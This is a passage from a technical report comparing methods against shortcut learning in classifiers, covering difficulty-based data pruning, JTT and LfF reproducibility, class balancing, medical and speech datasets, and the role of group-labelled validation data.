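| CivilComments | 77.9 | 5.0 | 72.2 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 72.0 |
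| MultiNLI | 58.4 | 7.7 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| CelebA | 75.6 | 41.7 | 76.1 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 71.1 |

Keeping the hardest samples works better than random selection on the datasets with a strong, constructed shortcut. It works worse on CivilComments, MultiNLI and CelebA, which have weaker, natural correlations, whether 10% or 40% of the data is kept. On MetaShift, the better method differs between those two sizes. At 5% of the data, keeping the hardest samples did worse than random selection on seven of the ten datasets, including Waterbirds (31.9% against 44.7%).

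Some of these failures go well beyond reliance on the shortcut. The network trained on the hardest tenth of CivilComments had an average accuracy of 10% on a task with two labels, so it had almost certainly learned some useful pattern in reverse. The hardest comments are probably those in which the usual signs of toxicity point to the wrong label, so training only on them teaches the network the opposite of the general rule.

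On CelebA, training on the easiest 40% of samples by EL2N gave 79.0% worst-group accuracy, about twice the 38.3% from the hardest 40%. This gap has less to do with the shortcut than it seems, because every policy keeps all the blond people, including every blond man. They make up only 15% of the data, and each class's half of a 40% subset has room for 20%. The policies therefore differ only in which non-blond faces they add. The hardest of these are presumably people with fairly light hair, and training on them would make the network less likely to answer "blond" for anyone. Training on the easiest would have the opposite effect, which fits the lower average accuracy they gave, 88.0% compared with 94.9%.

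### Which samples, as well as how many from each group

Dharmasiri and colleagues suspected that difficulty within each group also matters. They built subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C that had the same number of images from each group, and so the same bias level, but filled the places either at random or with the hardest images of the group. The hardest images gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy. In very small subsets, leaving out the top 3% of scores often helped, even though it made the subset slightly more biased. (Mislabelled samples also score high, which may be part of the reason.)

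Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, analyse a simple case that suggests another reason. They look at whole classes instead of groups within them. Two classes are normally distributed along a line, with means −1 and 1 and standard deviations 0.5 and 1, and the classifier is a single threshold. With equal numbers from each class, the best threshold for average accuracy misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Both errors become 9.1% if the class sizes are in the same ratio as the standard deviations,

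N₀ / N₁ = σ₀ / σ₁,

so here the training set should contain twice as many samples from the wide class.

Removing samples works if they are chosen at random within each class. Vysogorets and colleagues compare this with a common pruning rule that removes the most typical samples, those close to their class mean. The rule removes more samples from the class with the narrower distribution, as it should, but the threshold hardly moves. This is because the best threshold lies where the two distributions cross, and removing samples near the means doesn't change the distributions there. When the researchers kept the rule's class sizes but chose the samples at random, worst-class accuracy improved.

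Their own method therefore uses errors only to set the size of each class, and picks samples within each class at random. They also show that average accuracy can be badly misleading. A pruning method based on how much a sample's predicted probability fluctuates arguably had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it had removed entire classes by the time it cut the data to 10%.

The analysis is consistent with the JTT experiment, in which random images from the same groups could replace the whole error set with almost no loss. In both cases, the errors are useful for deciding how many samples to take from each group, but much less useful for choosing individual samples.

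### A weak shortcut learned from a few hard samples

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, recommend removing the hardest samples instead of keeping them. They start from a setting where the usual signal is missing, in which a network learns to tell male from female faces in CelebA. In the training set, 10% of the men wear glasses and none of the women do. Glasses don't help identify the other 90% of men, so the shortcut is weak, but the network still learns it and its accuracy on women with glasses drops considerably.

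Errors during training don't show which samples are responsible for the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim trained a strongly regularised network, as in JTT, and found that its early errors did not separate the faces with glasses from the rest, even when half of the men wore them. The theorem on early losses predicts a similar result. With two equal classes and glasses on 10% of the men, α = 0.55, so the glasses would need to be more than ten times as strong as the core feature before the losses split. Upweighting has a further problem, because the training set has no women with glasses, the samples that would correct the shortcut.

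#### Planting the shortcut

To find out which samples teach a shortcut, Mulchandani and Kim added one to CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on the original images and ranked the images of one class by their error at epoch 10, using the EL2N formula. Because the images did not yet contain the shortcut, this ranking reflects only the difficulty of the core feature. They then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 images in that class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. At test time, they drew the same line through every image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the class that had the line in training.

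The network misclassified nearly all of the test images when the line was in the 100 hardest images, but almost none when it was in the 100 easiest, even with a wider line. In the easy case, the network used the line during the first half of training but later stopped. Mulchandani and Kim also added the line to groups of 100 images at other levels of difficulty, and the network's reliance on the line grew more than proportionally with difficulty.

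The shrinking correction under cross-entropy may explain this. Once the network recognises an easy image by its core feature, that image barely trains it to use any other feature. A hard image keeps a high loss for longer, and meanwhile the network can reduce that loss by relying on the line.

The effect also appears in text. Mulchandani and Kim removed all pairs with negation words from MultiNLI and added the word "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.42% without the planted word, 55.22% with it in the 100 easiest contradictions, and 1.04% with it in the 100 hardest. Here, planting the word in easy samples also did some harm, lowering accuracy by about 12 points.

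#### The pruning rule

In the weak-shortcut setting, men with glasses are spread evenly over all levels of difficulty, so removing the hardest faces also removes the hardest faces with glasses, without anyone having to identify them. Mulchandani and Kim remove the same proportion of the hardest samples from every class, because some classes are harder than others. Removing a small share this way clearly raised accuracy on women with glasses. They saw the same pattern in photographs in which a network mistook dog sleds for skis because both usually appear in snow.

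A more direct test used the glasses labels. Removing only the hardest 10% of the men with glasses considerably raised accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of the easiest ones did not improve it. *Better than Balancing* (2023) reports a related result with a method that estimates which training examples contribute most to a shortcut and removes them, without group labels for the training data.

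The rule fails when the shortcut is strong. In Waterbirds, a water background makes even an indistinct waterbird easy for the network to classify, so most aligned images fall in the easier half and the hardest images are largely bias-conflicting. Removing the hardest images would therefore make the bias worse. For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim instead use the true group labels and remove the hardest samples only from the aligned groups. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.81% to 90.93% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.88% on MultiNLI. They describe these results as state of the art, though group DRO scores higher on MultiNLI (77.7%) in the same comparison.

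Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from balancing the data rather than from removing hard images. Removing any images from the aligned groups brings the group sizes closer together, and the experiment also equalised the two classes. A comparison with random removal from the same groups would separate these effects, but the paper's results table doesn't include one.

### Two kinds of difficulty

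A sample can have a high loss because its core feature is hard to recognise or because it contradicts the shortcut. EL2N combines both causes in one number, and which one dominates depends on the data. If the shortcut is strong, a high score mostly means that the sample is bias-conflicting, so keeping high scorers helps. If the shortcut is weak, a high score mostly means that the core feature is hard to recognise. The network learns the shortcut from such hard samples when they also contain the spurious attribute, so removing high scorers helps.

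| | Easy core feature | Hard core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-aligned | Does little harm | Teaches the shortcut, so remove |
| Bias-conflicting | Teaches the core feature, so keep | Keep, except perhaps in a very small subset |

The practical difficulty is that engineers without group labels may not know how strong the shortcut is, and the wrong policy makes matters worse. Fazla and Hashemi try to avoid the choice by measuring the two kinds of difficulty separately. Their method, which they presented at a conference in August 2026, has these steps:

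1. Train a biased network for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give sample i the weight exp(−ℓᵢ / median loss). A sample with the median loss gets 0.37. If the median is 0.05, a conflicting sample with a loss of 3.00 gets practically zero.
2. Freeze the biased network and train a core network for the full number of epochs on the combined scores f_core(x) + ln p_biased(x). This is the product of experts described earlier.
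3. Average each sample's loss over all epochs, separately for the two networks. The biased network's average is the shortcut score, which is high for samples that contradict the shortcut. The core network's average, computed from its own output alone, is the core score, which is high for samples whose core feature is hard.
4. Divide the samples into two clusters by their loss curves under the biased network, and keep the cluster with high shortcut scores. If it is larger than the planned subset, draw from it at random.
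5. Fill the remaining places from the other cluster. For subsets of at least 40% of the data, take the samples with the lowest core scores. For smaller ones, sort the cluster into 50 equal bins by core score and draw equally from all of them, so that the subset stays varied.
6. Train an ordinary network on the subset, with losses weighted to balance the classes.

Birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds can be separated, so Fazla and Hashemi could check the scores against networks trained on only birds or only backgrounds. The shortcut score had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the average loss of the background-only network and 0.57 with the average loss of the bird-only network (1 would mean identical up to scale). A biased network trained with GCE, the loss used in LfF, separated the two less well, with similarities of 0.77 and 0.64.

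#### Results with a tenth of the data

The table gives worst-group accuracy for subsets of 10%, and for class-balanced ERM on all the data.

| Training set | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
| Random 10% | 62.15 | 1.82 | 65.97 | 51.07 |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.13 | 52.67 | 35.19 | 28.53 |
| Group-balanced 10%, true group labels | 92.67 | 71.68 | 70.14 | 84.00 |
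| Two-score method, 10% | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |

The two-score method beats training on all the data by between 6 and 27 points. EL2N does nearly as well on Waterbirds but does worse than a random subset on UrbanCars-B. Dharmasiri and colleagues had found the opposite on that dataset, with 44.4% for the hardest tenth and 32.4% for a random tenth. The two groups trained their networks with different settings, so the ranking of selection policies can depend on how a network is trained.

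Using less data does not save computation here. Fazla and Hashemi train on the 10% subset for ten times as many epochs, so the final run takes as long as one on the full data, and computing the scores takes another 1.1 times that. The benefit comes when engineers reuse the subset. Subsets chosen with a ResNet-50 also improved three other image networks by 8 to 16 points on Waterbirds.

#### What the core score adds

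The 10% figure suits some of these datasets particularly well. In Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, 5% of the images are bias-conflicting. A 10% subset that contains all of them and fills the other half at random from the aligned images is free of the correlation. For Waterbirds, that would be about 184 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on each background. In general, the best share is

r = 2(1 − α),

if a share α of every class is aligned and the method finds the conflicting samples perfectly. A larger subset has to include more aligned images, so the bias returns. A smaller one consists mainly of conflicting images, which can teach the shortcut in reverse. The group-balanced selection on MetaShift shows signs of this. Its rule takes conflicting images first, and a tenth of the data is less than the 300 that exist, so it contained nothing else and scored 70.14%. At 20% of the data it scored 80.79%.

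Most of the gain at 10% could thus come from finding the conflicting samples, with the core score contributing little. Subsets of 40% or more test the core score better, because at those sizes the method leaves out, by design, aligned images whose core feature is hard.

| Share of data | Waterbirds, two-score | Waterbirds, group-balanced | UrbanCars-B, two-score | UrbanCars-B, group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
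| 10% | 91.91 | 92.67 | 84.27 | 84.00 |
| 20% | 90.60 | 87.49 | 83.60 | 81.73 |
| 40% | 88.63 | 86.55 | 81.87 | 76.27 |
| 60% | 83.52 | 83.54 | 80.40 | 72.80 |
| 80% | 83.71 | 81.52 | 73.87 | 70.27 |

Accuracy falls as the subset grows, roughly as expected from the formula. On UrbanCars-B, the two-score method's lead over the group-balanced selection, which uses the true group labels, grows from almost nothing at 10% to more than seven points at 60%. The lead on Waterbirds is smaller and less regular.

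Colored MNIST provides the cleanest comparison. On this dataset, Fazla and Hashemi always choose the easiest aligned images, those with the lowest core scores, whatever the size of the subset. When they replaced the clustering step with the true group labels, their 10% subset contained the same conflicting images as the group-balanced subset and differed only in its aligned images. Choosing the easiest aligned images gave 88.26%, against 71.68% for choosing them at random. The random result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 13.83 points), but the direction of the difference agrees with the planted-line experiment, in which easy images with the shortcut did almost no harm.

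All four datasets have a strong shortcut, with at least 83% of the samples aligned. Fazla and Hashemi did not test a weak shortcut, such as the glasses. Their biased network would probably have trouble with one, because it learns from the samples with the lowest loss, and in Mulchandani and Kim's experiments a low loss did not indicate which men wore glasses.

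## How large are the reported gains?

The papers that introduced LfF and JTT reported gains over ERM of up to 34 points. When other teams reran both methods, LfF's gains on constructed datasets with balanced labels held up, but most of JTT's lead over ERM disappeared once researchers tuned ERM as carefully as JTT. Where a gain remains, balancing the labels often improves performance just as much.

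### The original claims

The table gives results from 2020 and 2021. For Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, *Learning from Failure* reports accuracy on the unbiased evaluation set after training on data with 99.5% bias-aligned samples. The other four rows give worst-group accuracies from Liu and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Benchmark | ERM | LfF | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap that JTT closes | Average accuracy, JTT minus ERM |
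|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 35.34 | 63.39 | – | 59.67 | – | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 17.93 | 31.66 | – | 29.26 | – | – |
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 78.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75% | −4.0 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 77.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81% | −7.6 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 70.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48% | −3.8 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95% | −1.5 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but it closes only about half on MultiNLI, where its error set hardly raises the worst group's share of the training data. LfF closes 72% of the gap on CelebA and between 11% and 29% on the other three datasets.

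JTT's average accuracy is 4.2 points below ERM's over the four datasets. On CelebA, which has 19,962 test photographs, JTT makes about 2,400 errors and ERM about 880, but JTT classifies at least 61 more of the 180 blond men correctly. Given its worst-group accuracy, JTT can make at most about 500 errors among the 2,660 blond people in the test set, so most of its errors must be people with other hair colours misclassified as blond. Group DRO gains more than JTT in worst-group accuracy on CelebA and loses only 2.7 points in average accuracy. CVaR DRO has a much worse trade-off, gaining 17 points in worst-group accuracy and losing 13 in average accuracy.

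On the two constructed datasets, LfF beats group DRO even though group DRO is given every group label, probably because the mismatched groups are tiny. When 99.5% of the samples are aligned, each mismatched pairing of digit and colour has only about three training images, which a network can easily memorise. In a second version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with different corruptions, both methods scored about 34%. LfF's lead over ERM on Colored MNIST shrinks to 8 points when 95% of the samples are aligned, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 it stays between 14 and 19 points at every level of alignment.

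Two of the comparisons described earlier reproduced these gains. On Colored MNIST with 0.5% conflicting samples, Ahn and colleagues measured a gain of 30 points for LfF, and Do and colleagues measured 13 points over an ERM baseline that was already at 80%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% conflicting samples, Do and colleagues measured a gain of 18.8 points, compared with 18.7 originally. Label balancing can't explain these results, because the ten classes are about equally common in both datasets.

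### Class balancing as a baseline

In Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, which were used for JTT, ERM does worst on a group with the rarer label. A method can therefore raise worst-group accuracy just by making the network more likely to predict that label.

Class reweighting draws training samples so that each label appears equally often, using only the labels that every training set already has. In CelebA, this raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, it raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5%, but 95% of each kind of bird still has the matching background, so the background remains just as useful as a shortcut.

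On CivilComments, where JTT's error set consists mostly of toxic comments, JTT and class reweighting are almost the same method. JTT gives the error set a weight of 6, and class reweighting gives each toxic comment 7.8 times the weight of a non-toxic one.

Idrissi and colleagues tested simple balancing on all four datasets in 2021. Subsampling, one form of balancing, discards data until the classes or groups are equal in size. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

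| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
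| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

JTT clearly beats ERM only on CivilComments, where it gains 6.5 points and class reweighting gains 6.2. On average scores, JTT closes 9% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while class reweighting closes 39%. JTT also took almost twice as long to train per epoch.

This comparison may be slightly unfair to JTT, which has six settings to tune while ERM and class reweighting have four, so 50 trials cover JTT's options less thoroughly. JTT's CelebA result also varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 7.7 points), so scoring four points below ERM on that dataset is weak evidence that JTT is worse.

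MultiNLI is a useful check because its three labels are equally common, so class reweighting has no class imbalance to correct. JTT gained nothing there either. Group DRO scored at least ten points higher than both methods, so much better results were possible.

Results also depend on how the classes are balanced. Class subsampling did worse than ERM on average, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. They suggest that it can accidentally discard most of a rare group. On Waterbirds, for example, it keeps all the waterbirds but only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

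### A better-tuned ERM

JTT's lead over ERM disappeared mostly because ERM improved. ERM's average worst-group accuracy was 62.6% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and 77.6% in those of Idrissi and colleagues, while JTT's fell from 80.1% to 76.2%. These averages cover the three datasets other than CivilComments, which is excluded because the two teams may have scored different sets of groups on it.

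Much of ERM's strength comes from regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay (in effect the ℓ₂ penalty described earlier) and no early stopping, ERM lost 9.4 points on average. Their best ERM model on CelebA used weight decay a thousand times the weakest they tried, and their best on Waterbirds used batches of only four images. Small batches make training noisier, which may weaken the shortcut in the same way as a large learning rate, but Idrissi and colleagues did not test that explanation.

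Published ERM scores on Waterbirds now range from 60.0%, reported by Sagawa and colleagues, to 85.5%. That 25.5-point spread is larger than JTT's original gain of 14.1 points, so a gain over ERM means little unless we know how the ERM model was tuned.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, the largest independent comparison, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on twelve datasets of images, text and medical data. In their main comparison, they used no group labels for training or tuning, and chose each model by its accuracy on the worst class. This is a harder test for JTT and LfF than the ones in the original papers. The table shows how JTT's lead over ERM, in points of worst-group accuracy, changed between the three studies.

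| Study | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +14.1 | +33.9 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | +0.1 | −4.1 | −0.1 | +6.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | +2.1 | −9.3 | −1.3 | −12.2 |

Over all twelve datasets, ERM averaged 59.9%, JTT 60.1% and LfF 52.9%. LfF beat ERM on only two datasets, including Waterbirds (75.0% against 69.1%). CVaR DRO and the focal loss each averaged about two points less than ERM. Class resampling, which balances the labels in each batch, averaged 64.3%, but more than 90% of its advantage over ERM came from two datasets with a strong label imbalance, CelebA and the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert.

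The scores for two of the medical datasets are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In this comparison, ERM scored 80.4% on hospital notes and 50.1% on X-rays from two hospitals. In the comparison where group labels were available, it scored 18.7% and 0.0%, even though ERM does not use those labels in training. Without these two datasets, the overall pattern is the same, with JTT 0.9 points below ERM and class resampling 4.6 points above it.

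Retraining only the last layer on class-balanced data did better still, averaging 66.1%. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues independently varied how they trained the features and the last layer. Balancing the data during last-layer training gained 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and 11.9 on those with imbalanced labels, while balancing it during feature learning gained nothing on either. This supports the assumption behind last-layer retraining that ERM networks often learn the core feature.

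Neither kind of balancing helped on datasets where the test images had attributes that never appeared in training. When an attribute was rare in training, balancing during feature learning gained about one point and balancing the last layer gained nothing. The remaining improvements were therefore limited to spurious correlations and label imbalance, and most came from simple balancing.

### Copied baselines

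Some recent papers still compare against the original figures. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), which proposes generating synthetic images for underrepresented parts of the training set, takes its JTT and LfF baselines for Waterbirds and CelebA from earlier papers. Its LfF figures, 78.0% and 77.2%, match those that Liu and colleagues measured, and *Learning from Failure* did not include experiments on Waterbirds.

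Copied results can also mix figures from different models. Luo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 40.6% and an average accuracy of 88.0% for JTT without group labels on CelebA. The 40.6% comes from a model tuned for average accuracy, and the 88.0% from one tuned for worst-group accuracy.

The new method reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, which is 16 and 41 points above the ERM results in the same paper. Its lead over the ERM results of Idrissi and colleagues would be 4 and 6 points. They tuned their ERM model with group labels, which the new method does without, so a fair estimate of the gain is probably between the two.

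Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) reran JTT in *SpurCon* and got 84.5% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The original 86.7% is within one standard deviation of this result. JTT's score on Waterbirds therefore seems reproducible when group labels are available for tuning, and the uncertainty is mainly about how far ERM scores below it.

Even a careful rerun may overstate the gains to expect in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the original papers often used validation data with many minority samples, which makes tuning easier than it would be with scarce and biased data.

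### Hospital data

Medical datasets often combine a shortcut with a rare disease, so a gain in worst-group accuracy can be misleading. Yang and colleagues trained models to predict patients' deaths from their first 48 hours of hospital notes, with gender as the attribute. Gender and death were almost unrelated in this data, but only about one patient in ten died. With group labels available for tuning, worst-group accuracy was 18.7% for ERM, 62.7% for LfF and 65.9% for JTT.

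However, neither method made the model better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, was 85.3% for ERM, 85.1% for LfF and 84.9% for JTT. The methods had mainly made the model predict death more often, and class reweighting had a similar effect (60.5% worst-group accuracy). Under JTT, worst-class precision, which is the precision for whichever label has the lower value, fell from 63.1% to 23.4%. That label is presumably death, which would mean that more than three quarters of the deaths JTT predicted did not happen. Across their benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision.

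Another of their datasets closely matches the pneumonia example from the start of this report. They combined X-rays from two sources so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Under 2% of the images show pneumonia. The results below are again from the setting with group labels, and the first row shows the score a rule based only on the source would get.

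| Method | All X-rays | Average of the two labels | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the X-ray only | 90 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| ERM | 98.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Balanced softmax | 89.1 | 90.0 | 50.4 | 0.5 |
| JTT | 94.1 | 82.2 | 55.2 | 0.0 |
| LfF | 9.9 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 5.4 |
| Class reweighting | 88.0 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 19.4 |
| Group DRO | 84.0 | 59.7 | 55.9 | 19.3 |

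ERM's scores are what a model would get by labeling everyone healthy. Balanced softmax corrects the network's output for the label frequencies, and its scores are almost identical to those of the source rule. Once the correction removed the rare label's disadvantage, the network apparently relied on the shortcut. JTT's scores suggest that its network also relied largely on the shortcut. The LfF network seems to have labeled nearly everyone as having pneumonia. Class reweighting and group DRO did best of the methods shown, but their worst-group results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 8 and 14 points.

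On CheXpert, where the task was to detect any abnormality, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 60.4% without group labels. But class resampling reached 74.3%, and LfF fell to 13.7%. The attribute and the label are almost unrelated in this dataset, so there was hardly a shortcut to remove.

Nadir and colleagues used CheXpert to train models to recognise a collapsed lung, a different task that does have a strong shortcut. About 98% of the training images with a collapsed lung also showed a medical device, such as a chest tube, and about 98% of those without any finding showed no device. The two labels were about equally common, so label balancing could not help much. JTT reached 57.3% on the worst group.

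A simple linear classifier on features from a pretrained medical image model scored 35.6%, and 71.0% when the samples were weighted to balance the groups. The group labels for the weighting were estimated from ten hand-labelled images per group. JTT used a different network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, so part of the difference between its score and the classifier's may come from the features. The paper reports no ERM results for that network, so JTT's gain over ERM is unknown.

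They ran the same methods on ISIC 2020, a skin image dataset in which the shortcut was a ruler next to the lesion. By their estimated labels, 3.8% of training images with a ruler showed a malignant lesion, compared with 1.4% of those without. This correlation is weak compared with the label imbalance, since only about 2% of all images were malignant. The unweighted linear classifier had an average accuracy of 98.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%, the same as calling every lesion benign. JTT raised worst-group accuracy to 51.0%, but its AUC was 87.2%, less than a point above the linear classifier's. The test set has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler, so accuracy on that group has a standard error of about ten points.

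### Speech emotion recognition

In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) ran LfF and twelve other methods on emotional speech recorded from podcasts and by actors. They selected the training data so that one gender was 20 times as common as the other for each emotion. In the podcast data, for example, most angry speakers were men and most sad ones were women. They measured how much more often the model recognised an emotion in one gender than in the other, combined over all emotions. The table gives this gap for two pretrained speech models, WavLM and XLSR. Lower is better.

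| Method | Podcasts, WavLM | Actors, WavLM | Podcasts, XLSR | Actors, XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| LfF | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Weight based on 1 − p_B | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Reweighting with gender labels | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Lin and colleagues describe LfF as one of the two most robust methods because it reduced the gaps with little loss of accuracy. But the reductions are small. With WavLM on the actors' recordings, three of their four gap measures matched ERM's to two decimal places. Reweighting with gender labels roughly halved the gap in most cases. With WavLM, it brought the podcast gap down to the level measured after training on equal numbers of men and women. It also lowered the average F1 score on the podcasts from 0.43 to 0.37, while LfF's was 0.42.

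All the methods in this comparison, including ERM, used a loss that already balanced the emotions. LfF could therefore improve on ERM only by correcting for gender, and it did little of that.

### Glaucoma detection

In *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision*, Akash, Murray and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on retinal photographs and clinical notes from 10,000 patients. The method focuses on the samples with the highest losses, as CVaR DRO does, and gives more weight to images whose gradients point in a direction that would reduce those losses. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model and used no demographic data in training.

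The difference in error rates between groups fell for ethnicity (from 17.1 to 3.5 points), language, age and marital status, but rose for race (from 24.0 to 36.4) and gender (from 5.2 to 11.5). AUC rose from 58.2% to 70.2% for Spanish speakers and from 57.9% to 63.1% for Hispanic patients, but fell by one to two points for white, non-Hispanic and English-speaking patients. Spanish speakers make up only 1.7% of the dataset, or about 34 of the 2,000 test patients, so the largest improvement in AUC is also one of the least certain.

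## How much do the gains depend on group labels for validation?

Every score in the last section depends on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts. They include the learning rate, the strength of the ℓ₂ penalty and the number of epochs, plus each method's own settings, such as T and λ_up for JTT. To choose them, engineers train a network with each of many combinations and compare the results on a validation set, labelled data kept out of training. They usually pick the settings with the highest average accuracy, but Liu and colleagues picked those with the highest worst-group accuracy, which requires a group label for every validation sample. So although JTT and LfF train without group labels, the scores used to support JTT depend on them.

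### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues also chose settings by average validation accuracy, as someone without group labels might do. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
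| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and LfF loses 34 and 53. All three methods end up below the same paper's ERM scores of 72.6% and 47.2%, but that comparison is unfair to them because Liu and colleagues tuned ERM on group labels too.

Idrissi and colleagues measured the same loss for ERM and for simple balancing. The scores below are averages over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The last column is the score with group labels minus the reported loss.

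| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| JTT | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Without group labels for validation, JTT falls 3.5 points behind ERM, and class reweighting is the best of the three methods that train without group labels. Group labels also help more in the validation set than in the training set. ERM with group labels for validation scores 73.5%, higher than group DRO or group subsampling with labels only for training.

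### Why the settings drift

The worst group's accuracy has little effect on average accuracy. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA, so raising their accuracy from ERM's 47.2% to JTT's 81.1% adds only 0.3 points to the average. A small loss on any of the larger groups cancels that gain. Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy therefore does little to favour settings that help blond men, and it probably favours a λ_up close to 1, which makes JTT nearly the same as ERM.

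Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker ℓ₂ penalty and more epochs. This is especially harmful for JTT, whose two networks share nearly all settings apart from the number of epochs. A weaker penalty chosen for the second network also applies to the first, which may then fit every training image. If it does, the error set is empty and the second stage is ordinary training.

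The length of the first stage matters for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues varied it between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower on either side. A network trained too briefly presumably still misclassifies many ordinary images, while one trained too long has memorised the unusual ones.

Weak regularisation may explain about half of the loss. When Idrissi and colleagues kept the group labels for tuning but allowed only weak regularisation, JTT lost 9.9 points on average, compared with 19.7 when they tuned it for average accuracy.

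### How many labels are enough?

A validation set is much smaller than a training set, and Liu and colleagues found that JTT can manage with only part of it.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA images | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 86.7 | 19,867 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 240 | 84.0 | 3,973 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 119 | 86.9 | 1,987 | 81.1 |
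| One twentieth | 60 | 76.0 | 993 | 82.2 |

JTT held up with a tenth of the labels on both datasets, then lost more than ten points on Waterbirds with a twentieth. (The caption of the original table places this drop on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.)

Labelling 119 images takes very little time, but a real dataset would require more labels. The Waterbirds validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so about one image in nine shows a waterbird on land, and 119 images contain about 13 of them. Annotators would have to label about 1,100 images to find that many in data distributed like the training set. A sample of 60 images contains only six or seven waterbirds on land, so a single mistake changes the group's accuracy by about 15 points. The 993 CelebA images should contain only about nine blond men, so JTT's good result there may be partly luck.

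A small number of group labels also doesn't help anyone who hasn't yet discovered the shortcut. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) gives the example of MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset that has no group labels for hospital tags, strips and medical devices, all of which may correlate with the diagnosis.

### Worst-class accuracy

Accuracy on the class the model handles worst can serve as a validation criterion without any extra labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training, for many methods on twelve datasets. Worst-group accuracy at the chosen stopping points was on average 2.4 points below the highest reached in the same run, compared with 10.2 points when stopping at the highest average accuracy.

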